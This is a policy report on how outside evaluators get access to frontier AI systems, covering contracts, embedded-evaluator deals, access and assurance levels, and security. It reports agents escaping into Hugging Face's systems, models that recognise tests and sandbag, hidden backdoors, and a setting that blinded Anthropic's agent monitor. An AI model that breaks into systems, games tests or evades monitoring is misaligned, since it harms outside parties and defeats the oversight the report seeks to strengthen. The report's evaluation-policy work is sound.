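# Regulator-recognised standard-setting bodies for third-party evaluation access to AI systems

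## Evaluator access to AI systems and who sets its terms

A handful of companies develop the most capable AI models and decide who may examine them. Outside organisations called evaluators test these models for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, or check the companies' claims about their own safety work. An evaluator can test only what the developer gives it access to, and in 2026 the two sides still agreed the terms of that access mostly by private contract.

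An alternative is an access standard, which specifies in writing what a developer must give an evaluator, under what conditions and for how long. A standard-setting body would draft and update the standard. A regulator could then recognise the body by formally deciding that it meets set criteria, which would give its standards some legal effect. Regulators have used this arrangement for access to bank account data, but none appears to have used it for AI evaluation as of December 2026. The case for it therefore depends on how well private contracts work and how closely access for AI evaluation resembles access to bank account data.

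### Why the depth of access matters

An evaluator typically gives a model questions or staged situations and studies the responses. Some tests measure what the model can do in fields such as hacking or biology. Others look for bad conduct, such as lying or taking on work that nobody assigned. Some evaluators examine a company's safety procedures instead of its models. Developers also run tests themselves. The usual reason for bringing in outsiders is that they know particular fields well and think of new ways to probe a model, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

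An outside evaluator's findings depend on what the developer lets it see. If an AI agent carries out a task on its own over many steps, an evaluator who sees only the finished work cannot tell whether the agent solved the problem or found a way round it. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, therefore argue that evaluators must examine the whole course of an agent's actions. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, similarly argue that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a company's tests, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, an auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies, while at the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and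 think the top two are not yet feasible.

Access also includes the time evaluators have to work. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two nonprofits, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Redwood Research, then examined OpenAI's internal records. They had planned two days on site. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the work took six days over three visits, and that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had flagged gaps in the data. Under the original plan, they would have based their report on less complete records. Even with six days, they had to hand much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment"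 doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

An access standard would settle what evaluators can look at, but more access does not make their methods good or their findings certain. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from a test about how a model behaves outside that test's setting. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour to pass them.

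### Access by contract

Developers usually give evaluators access beyond the public product under one-off contracts. Brundage and colleagues observe that the public rarely sees the terms, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Even a federal evaluator, the US AI Safety Institute, has had to rely on developers' consent. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic made a non-binding agreement to share major new models with the institute, as Engadget reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic agree to share their models*.

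SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, reported that OpenAI agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release. SecureBio got four, and cut the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary list of minimum operating conditions that several evaluators have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said evaluators get so little time because the companies "have all the bargaining power".

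A contract seen by Reuters bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies put such clauses in most of their contracts, and in most industries they do little harm. In AI evaluation, however, the information a company considers its intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risk.

Developers can also influence evaluators outside the terms of a contract. METR and Redwood said that they changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of the Hugging Face report after OpenAI's comments. They stood by the findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said that some of their judgement calls were shaped by not wanting to deter developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed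 to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, quoted evaluators as telling her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Her account is second-hand, but it is consistent with what METR and Redwood said.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes that companies and governments pay into a common pool to fund evaluators, so that developers don't pay them directly. She compares the present arrangement to the bond-rating business before 2008, when sellers of bonds could shop around for the rating they wanted. A common pool would replace the fee, but developers could still refuse evaluators access. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, yet it disclosed that its free use of their products and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with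 them.

### The embedded-evaluator pledges and the White House accord

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Within ten days OpenAI had published its own terms for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists four areas of work and seven principles, which include time for the company to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

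At the end of that month President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord has four safety measures, including a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". It is voluntary, although Trump has called it "morally binding". The signatories did not settle how the reviews should proceed. CNBC, in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), reported that questions were still open about who funds embedded evaluators, what access they get and to whom they report.

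The companies and the evaluators then negotiated those points in private. Two unnamed people told Reuters that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. By 8 October Anthropic had apparently softened its position in some of the talks.

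On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, which Reuters described in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators on the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those on the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Only METR has top-tier access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

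| Evaluator and developer | Team and time | What the evaluator can reach | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can reach, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Its findings, with no veto; Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records; substantive talks with employees off an approved list only once OpenAI knows of them | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
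| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, including the raw text of their reasoning, and selected internal tests | Its report, after any redactions that OpenAI requests; nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the fullest public account of such a contract. OpenAI reviews and approves the Transluce staff who will be embedded. Transluce can request more access during the assessment. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce may publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce takes disagreements to its contact at OpenAI, then to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. No one outside OpenAI and its foundation has a role in deciding the dispute. The committee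 also receives the unredacted report.

Transluce wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. METR's assessment at OpenAI covers a single large training run, which OpenAI acknowledged was narrower than METR had proposed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that assessors may ask to speak to employees outside the approved list, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that no standards for embedded evaluations exist, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

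ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the accord. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds it plausible that they satisfy the accord but says they do not satisfy Altman's pledge of employee-level access. These judgments can both be right, since the accord sets no level of access. The pledge is firmer, but nobody had written down which employee permissions it included, so outsiders have no agreed way to measure how far short OpenAI has fallen.

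Anthropic's arrangement is more generous, but its limits are already apparent. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR used its right to tell readers about the redactions and listed in a table which important evidence it could and could not discuss, but readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

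Anthropic's other embedded evaluator is Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic funds it directly, as Tom's Guide noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture also has a business partnership with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies. The evaluators' open letter opposed commercial ties of this kind, but it is not binding.

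### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, between the pledges and the first agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In a post printed in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it had dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR, and added that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says that OpenAI cited her repeated access to an executive's email, access that she had asked the company to cut off almost a year before.

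OpenAI says an internal investigation found violations of "clear policies for handling sensitive information", and that it dismissed no one for raising safety concerns. According to the Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI opened a leak inquiry after a news site described an undisclosed design feature of the Astra model on 1 September. It suspected the three of passing information about its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whom METR had contracted for the Hugging Face work. Security staff asked to examine their personal phones and found that some of the three had exchanged disappearing messages with him on Signal, an app OpenAI had not approved for the purpose. OpenAI says the use of Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals. The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside, and Greenblatt denies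 leaking any.

The public record does not show who is right. The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled, and OpenAI has referred to a further breach of trust without describing it. The dispute matters for evaluator access on either account, because evaluators learn a good deal from conversations with staff, and an employee whom the company had assigned to work with evaluators lost his job, at least as he understood it, over how he did so. Korbak has since asked companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors.

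The three feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, and on 8 October they wrote to its Safety and Security Committee, urging the company to keep working with outside researchers. OpenAI said that it agreed with their recommendations and was finalising contracts. METR is still one of the four assessors in November, but all three regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. They argue that the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. In the same week, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a loss of control.

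### Four roles

Proposals to replace private contracts often run together four jobs that different organisations can do.

- The **regulator** is a public authority with legal powers. It can oblige a developer to give access, recognise a standard-setting body and penalise a refusal.
- The **standard-setting body** writes the access standard and revises it. It need not test any model or vet any evaluator.
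- The **accreditation body** decides which evaluators are competent and independent enough to be let in, and can withdraw that status.
- The **evaluator** does the testing and reports what it finds.

The phrase "standards for evaluators" can mean rules about what evaluators must receive or rules about who qualifies as one, and this ambiguity causes much of the confusion. California's new laws, which provide for the state to designate expert AI auditors and keep a registry of evaluators, mainly concern who qualifies, or accreditation. One organisation may both write rules and enforce them. For example, Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American body that oversees the auditors of listed companies. The new body would write standards, subject to final government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

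At present, the developer does most of this itself. OpenAI has written principles and protocols for assessors, chosen the assessors, vetted their staff and kept the decision on further access. Evaluators have also begun to write standards. One of these, AEF-1, comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group whose chair, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at Transluce. SecureBio has already been able to compare its four days with the 20 days published in AEF-1, but it could not use the standard to obtain the other 16 because no developer has to follow it.

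Each role depends on the others. Accreditation does little for an evaluator if developers can refuse to admit it. Developers required to admit unvetted evaluators have a defensible reason to resist. If developers must give "adequate access", they and evaluators are likely to argue over what that means in every contract until some body defines it.

### Open banking as a comparison

Banking regulators have faced a similar problem. A bank holds a customer's account records, and the customer may want another firm to read them, such as a budgeting app that combines several accounts or a lender that checks income. Many such firms used to ask for the customer's banking password, log in as the customer, and copy what was on the screen. This was insecure, and banks could block it.

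Open banking rules require banks to let authorised firms access account data with the customer's consent. The firm, known as a third-party provider, sends the customer to his bank, where he proves his identity and approves what the firm may read and for how long. The bank then issues the firm a digital key that works only within those limits, so the firm doesn't need the customer's password. The firm uses the key to request data through an application programming interface (API), a defined way for one computer system to send requests to another.

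This works only if banks and providers use the same formats and security methods, so somebody has to write a standard. Banks know their own systems best, but they may also gain from a narrow or awkward standard because they often compete with the providers. Regulators have responded by recognising private standard-setting bodies or having new ones created, and have had to decide how much say the banks should get.

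In the comparison with open banking, the AI developer corresponds to the bank. It holds what others need, controls the systems they must use to reach it, and has commercial reasons to share little. The evaluator corresponds to the third-party provider, and model access corresponds to account data. Model access covers the model itself, earlier versions saved during training, records of what its agents did, internal documents and conversations with staff. In both fields, a standard would replace terms that each outsider must otherwise negotiate alone. Open banking connects large numbers of banks and apps, and common formats save all of them money. There are a few dozen AI evaluators worldwide, according to an estimate Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom gave to NPR, and they deal with a handful of developers, so the attraction of a standard for them is bargaining power.

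The comparison with open banking fails because evaluators have no equivalent of the bank customer, who authorises a provider's access to his own data and decides what it may see, for what purpose and until when. Users and the general public have the most at stake in an evaluator's findings, but they hold no account at the developer that they could open to an evaluator. Anthropic has also compared evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News in *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This analogy fits the work better, since an inspector also examines the institution as a whole. But inspectors enter on the authority of the state, while METR entered at Anthropic's invitation. In place of the customer, a law or a regulator would have to authorise evaluators' access and set its purpose and limits.

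Evaluation also lacks the fixed form of account data. A transaction has a date, an amount and a payee, so a conformance test, which checks whether an interface does what the standard says, can show whether a bank has returned them correctly. OpenAI, in *strengthening safety with external testing*, describes independent lab work as open-ended testing in which outside teams apply their own methods. What they need next may depend on what they have just found, as it did when METR and Redwood noticed the gaps in the Hugging Face records. A standard could still fix some quantities, such as a minimum number of days. For the rest, it would have to set out how an evaluator asks for more, how soon the developer must answer, and who settles the matter if the developer refuses.

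Leaks from AI developers are also harder to repair than leaks of bank data. When one customer's account data leaks, the harm falls mainly on that customer, and the bank can often put it right by changing credentials and paying compensation, though a careless provider can expose many accounts at once. No one can recall the design of a model once a competitor has learned it, and Anthropic adds that some safety information could help malicious actors. The precautions that Reuters found under discussion reflect these risks: company employees would watch embedded teams at work, and an evaluator embedded at one developer could not work at another at the same time. With so few qualified people in the field, the second restriction would reduce the amount of evaluation. An open banking standard can usually assume that whatever the customer has agreed to share is safe for the provider to see. A standard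 for evaluators would need separate rules for what they may see, what they may publish and what stays closed to them. Anthropic has put model architecture in the last group, but it is also what the dismissed OpenAI researchers wanted outsiders to worry about.

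## What a standard for evaluator access has to specify

AEF-1 is the closest thing evaluators have to an access standard. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises its conditions. Evaluators must be able to put open-ended queries to the model and ideally examine its internals, with enough computing power and time to explore, and they must control their own methods and conclusions. Most of these conditions depend on what counts as enough. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but it doesn't specify what "appropriate" access to the model means in practice, so a developer could offer very little access and believe in good faith that it had complied.

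*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing general terms for access with lists. Its taxonomy has separate categories for access to the model, information about the model and the time allowed. A standard would also need clauses on security, confidentiality, publication and disputes, because a developer that has granted access can still use restrictions in any of these areas to keep a finding from the public.

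### The version of the model and the date

Developers keep adjusting a model until release, so an evaluator may test a different version from the one the public gets. SecureBio asks for a version as close as possible to the one the developer will release, with the same tools, settings and safeguards, which shows what an ordinary user would encounter. It also asks for a version without safety filters or safety training, which shows what somebody could get out of the model after defeating its safeguards. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues add checkpoints to this list, which are copies of the model saved at various points in training.

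An early start gives evaluators more time but a less finished model. Over 20 business days, a model can change so much that the results no longer describe what the developer releases. A standard could therefore require the main tests on a near-final version, followed by a list of later changes and a short retest. Evaluators also need the tested version to stay available after newer ones replace it, because otherwise nobody can repeat the tests.

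A standard that schedules evaluator access by counting back from a model's release date misses models that only the developer's own staff use. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during internal testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that evaluators work inside companies continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes. It allows periodic visits as a stopgap where that isn't yet feasible. It also lists unannounced visits as an option, though no developer is known to have accepted them.

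### Depth of access to the model

An evaluator without pre-release access can only test the commercial product. The product's safeguards may hide what the model can do, and its usage limits may prevent enough testing. Any dangerous ability the evaluator finds is already available to the public. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues divide pre-release access into three levels of depth.

With black-box access, an evaluator sends the model inputs and reads its outputs. Black-box access can include checkpoints and a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. It can also let the evaluator turn the classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous inputs or outputs, on or off. Finally, it can include the model's raw reasoning, the text it produces before its answer, which helps an evaluator tell whether the model can't do a task or is declining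 to do it.

Grey-box access lets an evaluator see and change part of the model's workings. A language model builds its answer from small pieces of text called tokens, and gives every possible next token a score, or logit. The evaluator can read these scores, or the log-probabilities computed from them, and change how the model chooses among the tokens. The evaluator can also see the classifiers' outputs and some of the activations, which are the numbers that pass through the model's layers. Finally, it can fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on the evaluator's own data, which may bring out abilities that safety training had hidden but not removed.

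With white-box access, the evaluator can view and alter all the activations and read the gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would affect its output. The evaluator can also choose its own goal for fine-tuning and test the classifiers separately. On models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are public, researchers have used such methods to find harmful behaviour that had not shown up through questions and answers alone.

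A standard can't rely on these labels, though. Brundage and colleagues, writing in the same month, count logits as part of black-box access, their lowest level, while Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues class them as grey-box. A developer and an evaluator could both agree to "black-box access" and expect different things, so the clause has to name each function that the developer must switch on.

### Documents and staff

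Documents help an evaluator interpret a model's behaviour. For instance, a model may refuse a question about a pathogen because it lacks the relevant information, or because of a line in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues sort the information in such documents into four types and three degrees of disclosure.

| Information | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
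|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Topics and sources left out; topics with both harmless and harmful uses ("dual-use"); the specification of intended behaviour; subjects of fine-tuning and safety training | Share of dual-use material, how much got past the filters, and how common it is by language and medium | Composition in figures; methods of selecting, filtering and generating data; controlled searches of the data |
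| Deployment | System prompt; the model's tools and permissions | Non-public settings for tools, data and applications; settings that govern how the model picks its words | Design of the software that lets the model act as an agent, including its filters on outside information |
| The developer's own tests | Statements about results, conflicting results, dangerous tendencies and methods of drawing out abilities | Methods, frequency, sample sizes, coverage and margins of error | Full reports, transcripts of attacks on the model, analyses of how well safeguards work, and acceptable-use policies |
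| Safety measures | List of measures, types of incident tracked and known weaknesses | Design, thresholds and error rates of filters and monitors; techniques for keeping the model's stated reasoning faithful | Direct access to the filters; safety training data; internal rules on what employees can reach |

Even complete documentation may describe how the developer designed a system and miss how it runs. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to Charnock, Williams and colleagues, METR found that changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify the agents' traffic, which made monitoring much less likely. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator working off-site with only the model and written reports would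 have had little chance of finding it.

For embedded evaluators, Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended. If an evaluator asked for more, the developer would have to provide it or give a specific reason for refusing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, would instead have developers provide "only the minimum information necessary". Under that rule, the evaluator would have to show why it needs a document, which is hard if it has never seen the document.

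After the dismissals at OpenAI, a standard would also need a clause on conversations between employees and evaluators. It could state which employees may take part, through which channels and on what subjects, and protect those who follow these rules.

### Query limits and computing budget

Developers commonly limit how many requests a customer can send in a given time, and a limit of this kind can decide what a test is able to find. Suppose that an AI agent does something dangerous in a share *p* of its attempts at a task, and that each attempt, or run, is independent of the others. One run goes well with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* runs all go well with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The evaluator therefore sees at least one failure with probability

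1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If the agent fails once in 1,000 runs on average, *p* is 0.001. With a limit of 100 runs a day, the evaluator's chances are as follows.

| Days of access | Runs | Chance of seeing at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 39% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 63% |
| 20 | 2,000 | 86% |
| 30 | 3,000 | 95% |

With a limit of 100 runs a day, a figure chosen only for illustration, an evaluator with five days has a 39% chance of seeing this failure. The developer could raise the chance to 95% by allowing 30 days, or by raising the limit to 600 runs a day for the same five days. SecureBio got four days with Astra instead of five, which would have cut the chance to 33% under the same assumed limit of 100 runs. A failure this rare can still matter a great deal, since an agent that performs the task a million times a day would fail about 1,000 times a day.

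The same arithmetic limits what an evaluator can conclude from seeing no failures. With 95% confidence, it can rule out only failure rates above about 0.6% after 500 clean runs, or above 0.1% after 3,000. A report of no failures therefore means little unless it gives the number of runs.

Real evaluations have fewer useful runs than the limit suggests. An evaluator with ten situations to test can give each only 50 of its 500 runs, which leaves a 5% chance of catching a one-in-1,000 failure in any given situation. Evaluators also use some runs to fix faulty tests or try different prompts to find out what the model is capable of. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, advises evaluators to choose numbers of test items and trials that balance statistical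 power against budget. Graders, whether human or AI, can also miss failures in the transcripts. If a grader catches only half of them, 3,000 runs give a 78% chance of detecting a one-in-1,000 failure instead of 95%.

The formula also assumes that every run has the same independent chance of going wrong. Runs from similar prompts may miss the same failures, so 3,000 of them can provide less information than 3,000 independent runs would. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular phrase sets off, may never appear in any number of runs without that phrase. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues say that such flaws can be very hard to detect from outside and easier to detect with white-box access. Deeper access can also reduce the number of runs needed. With log-probabilities, an evaluator can calculate how likely a short answer is without waiting for the model to give it.

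A clause on queries should count complete runs as well as requests, since an agent may send many requests in one run. It should set the daily limit, how many runs can happen at once, and how reliably the service must work. If the service fails for a day, the evaluator should get an extra day of access.

The clause also has to cover who pays for the computing and who can cut it off. Adan and colleagues count a provider's free credits as only partly under an evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them, but count a grant for a fixed period as the evaluator's own. In their study of 12 AI evaluation projects in Africa, those that designed their own tests but didn't control the resources had at most partial independence. The sample is small and the projects differ from tests of unreleased models, but an evaluator at OpenAI or Anthropic also depends on resources that its host can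 withdraw.

### Length of the evaluation

More time also lets evaluators do work that a larger quota would not. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues report that outside evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, they say, evaluators usually lack time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed, so they rely on public benchmarks and known attacks, which mostly turn up obvious problems. As of January 2026, when the paper was written, no leading company appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 business days.

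Longer evaluations take up the developer's staff time and may delay a release. A company that can't spare the days could partly make up for them by providing log-probabilities, or fuller documents so that evaluators don't have to work out the system for themselves. But evaluators with five days can't read a thousand pages of internal reports, and deeper access takes longer to use. If a standard let developers choose freely among time, documents and depth of access, some might offer documents that evaluators had no time to read.

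The clause should also say when the period begins. Evaluators lose working days if it begins when the parties sign the contract but the accounts don't work until the following week. It would be fairer to begin the period once the evaluator confirms that it can use every function the standard names.

### Three access levels

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues combine these elements into three access levels. Each includes everything in the level below it.

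| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box queries, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, raw reasoning, and classifiers the evaluator can switch off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over how the model picks tokens, log-probabilities and classifier verdicts | Full access to activations, gradients, logits and classifiers; fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator sets |
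| Information | Minimal disclosure, plus the design and performance of safety filters | Settings for tools and token choice; detailed methods of the developer's own tests | Contents and curation of training data, agent design, full test reports and transcripts, analyses of safeguards, filter thresholds, safety data and staff access rules |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
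| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Releases with a significant jump in ability | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

At AL1, an evaluator can report whether obvious dangers appeared and offer basic assurance if none did, but it can't say much about abilities that need unusual methods to bring out. At AL2, it can attack the safeguards with knowledge of how they work, fine-tune the model to look for suppressed abilities, and give a better-supported estimate of what the model can do. AL3 should allow the most accurate estimate of the limits of those abilities. The evaluator could also check the developer's published results against the developer's internal reports, and look inside the model for signs of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test.

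The access levels do not always match their descriptions. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues describe AL1 as providing "minimal information", but it includes details of safety filters that their taxonomy classes as substantial. They also describe AL2 as offering longer evaluation windows than AL1, yet set the same minimum of 20 business days for both. They call the levels descriptive and expect to revise them, and they would let a company offer different depths of access for the model, the information and the time. A standard-setting body could adopt their lists with little change, but they give only rough guidance on which releases need which level, so the body would have to decide that itself.

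### Four levels of assurance

Access levels describe what a developer makes available to evaluators, whereas the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose describe how far an outsider can rely on an audit's conclusions. AALs cover the whole company as well as the model.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Access | What auditors can find | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
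| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions through an API, with reasoning, logits and switchable classifiers; some documents and key staff; written statements from the company | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; basic failures of safeguards; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need sophisticated methods; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
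| AAL-2, moderate | At least months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; records of computing use; decision and incident records; interviews across the company | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; power to examine any system or decision; ongoing access to internal messages about safety | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs; changes that overturn earlier findings | Very sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties; tampered hardware |
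| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; inspection of data, weights and deployment settings; several independently chosen teams; short-notice visits to facilities | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs and systems with safeguards removed | Entirely new ways of evading detection; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues give an example of what an auditor could conclude at each level. At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that it had reproduced the company's own tests and that the company had followed its rules for approving the release. At AAL-3, the auditor could state that the company had made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. An AAL-4 audit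 should support claims about restrictions on a model even if the company had tried to cheat, which is why Brundage and colleagues compare it to verifying arms control treaties.

The paper describes its cost figures as very uncertain. Its January 2026 forecast was that AAL-2 would become practicable by the middle of the year, and that AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if heavy investment began soon. METR's autumn work at Anthropic resembles AAL-2 in some respects, since it draws on internal records and staff. But embedding evaluators is not enough for AAL-2, which also requires auditors to reproduce some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one the company has released.

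An access standard could use the two schemes together. The regulator or the public would first choose how much assurance a given kind of model needs, and the standard would then list the minimum access an evaluator must have to provide it. This order would prevent an evaluator with AL1 access from issuing a report that readers mistake for an AAL-2 audit.

### Security, staffing and secrecy

Deeper access gives an evaluator more to steal, lose or misuse. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues acknowledge that log-probabilities can be enough to work out a model's size and some of its architecture. With activations and gradients, an attacker might reconstruct further parts of the model, possibly even its weights. Evaluators who test the safeguards learn how to defeat them, and a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model in a cyberattack. The Frontier Model Forum wants evaluators to show that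 they can protect sensitive material before they receive any, which is a reasonable condition if the standard also specifies how to meet it.

Most of the proposed safeguards let evaluators use a model without having a copy of it. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and the evaluator works through an API. Accounts expire on a set date, logs record every action, and each person can access only what their work requires. A newer method runs the tests inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip, so that the developer can't see the tests and the evaluator can't copy the model. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, but only on small systems outside production.

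Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue that on-site work can be safer than remote work because the evaluator's login details never travel over the internet. But people on site overhear conversations, and staff may tell them things that no document contains. The proposed remedies are separate rooms, company laptops, escorts and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. American law already bars some senior bank examiners for a year from taking paid work at banks they have examined. An evaluator under such a bar might carry less risk than the developer's own employees, who may be free to move straight to a rival.

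The evidence for these safeguards comes largely from other industries, and it supports AL2 better than AL3. AL2 mostly combines forms of access that at least one developer had already offered, such as fine-tuning, control over sampling and log-probabilities. When Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues wrote, no outside evaluator was known to have tried white-box methods on a closed model, so their view that existing precautions can "likely" contain the risk remains a prediction for AL3.

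Developers also object that evaluations take up the time of engineers, security staff and lawyers, and that few employees know how to set up safe access. A developer could assign one employee to handle all the evaluators' requests, as companies in other industries do for their auditors. Standard contracts would save both sides much of the negotiation. Charnock, Williams and colleagues expect the relative burden to be heavier for evaluators, who may have to take people off other work because so few organisations can carry out evaluations.

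Confidentiality clauses cannot remove all of a developer's legal risk. Evaluators may find misconduct, and a court can order disclosure of what they wrote, as one did when it made Capital One, an American bank, produce a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue that developers must largely accept this risk, because evaluations are meant to find such problems. They also point out that while access is voluntary, companies that grant it take on legal risks that others can avoid by refusing. This is a good argument for applying an access standard to every large developer.

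Evaluators also have secrets to protect. SecureBio keeps some of its tests private and compares the results with those on tests it has shared, since a model that does much better on the shared tests may have seen them in training. It forbids developers to train on any of its tests, and reports overall scores so that developers can't tune a model to particular questions. Brundage and colleagues want test environments in which the developer cannot watch or influence the tests. The confidentiality clause therefore has to bind both sides, and the developer's security logs should not record the evaluator's questions in a form the developer's researchers can read.

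### Publication and disputes

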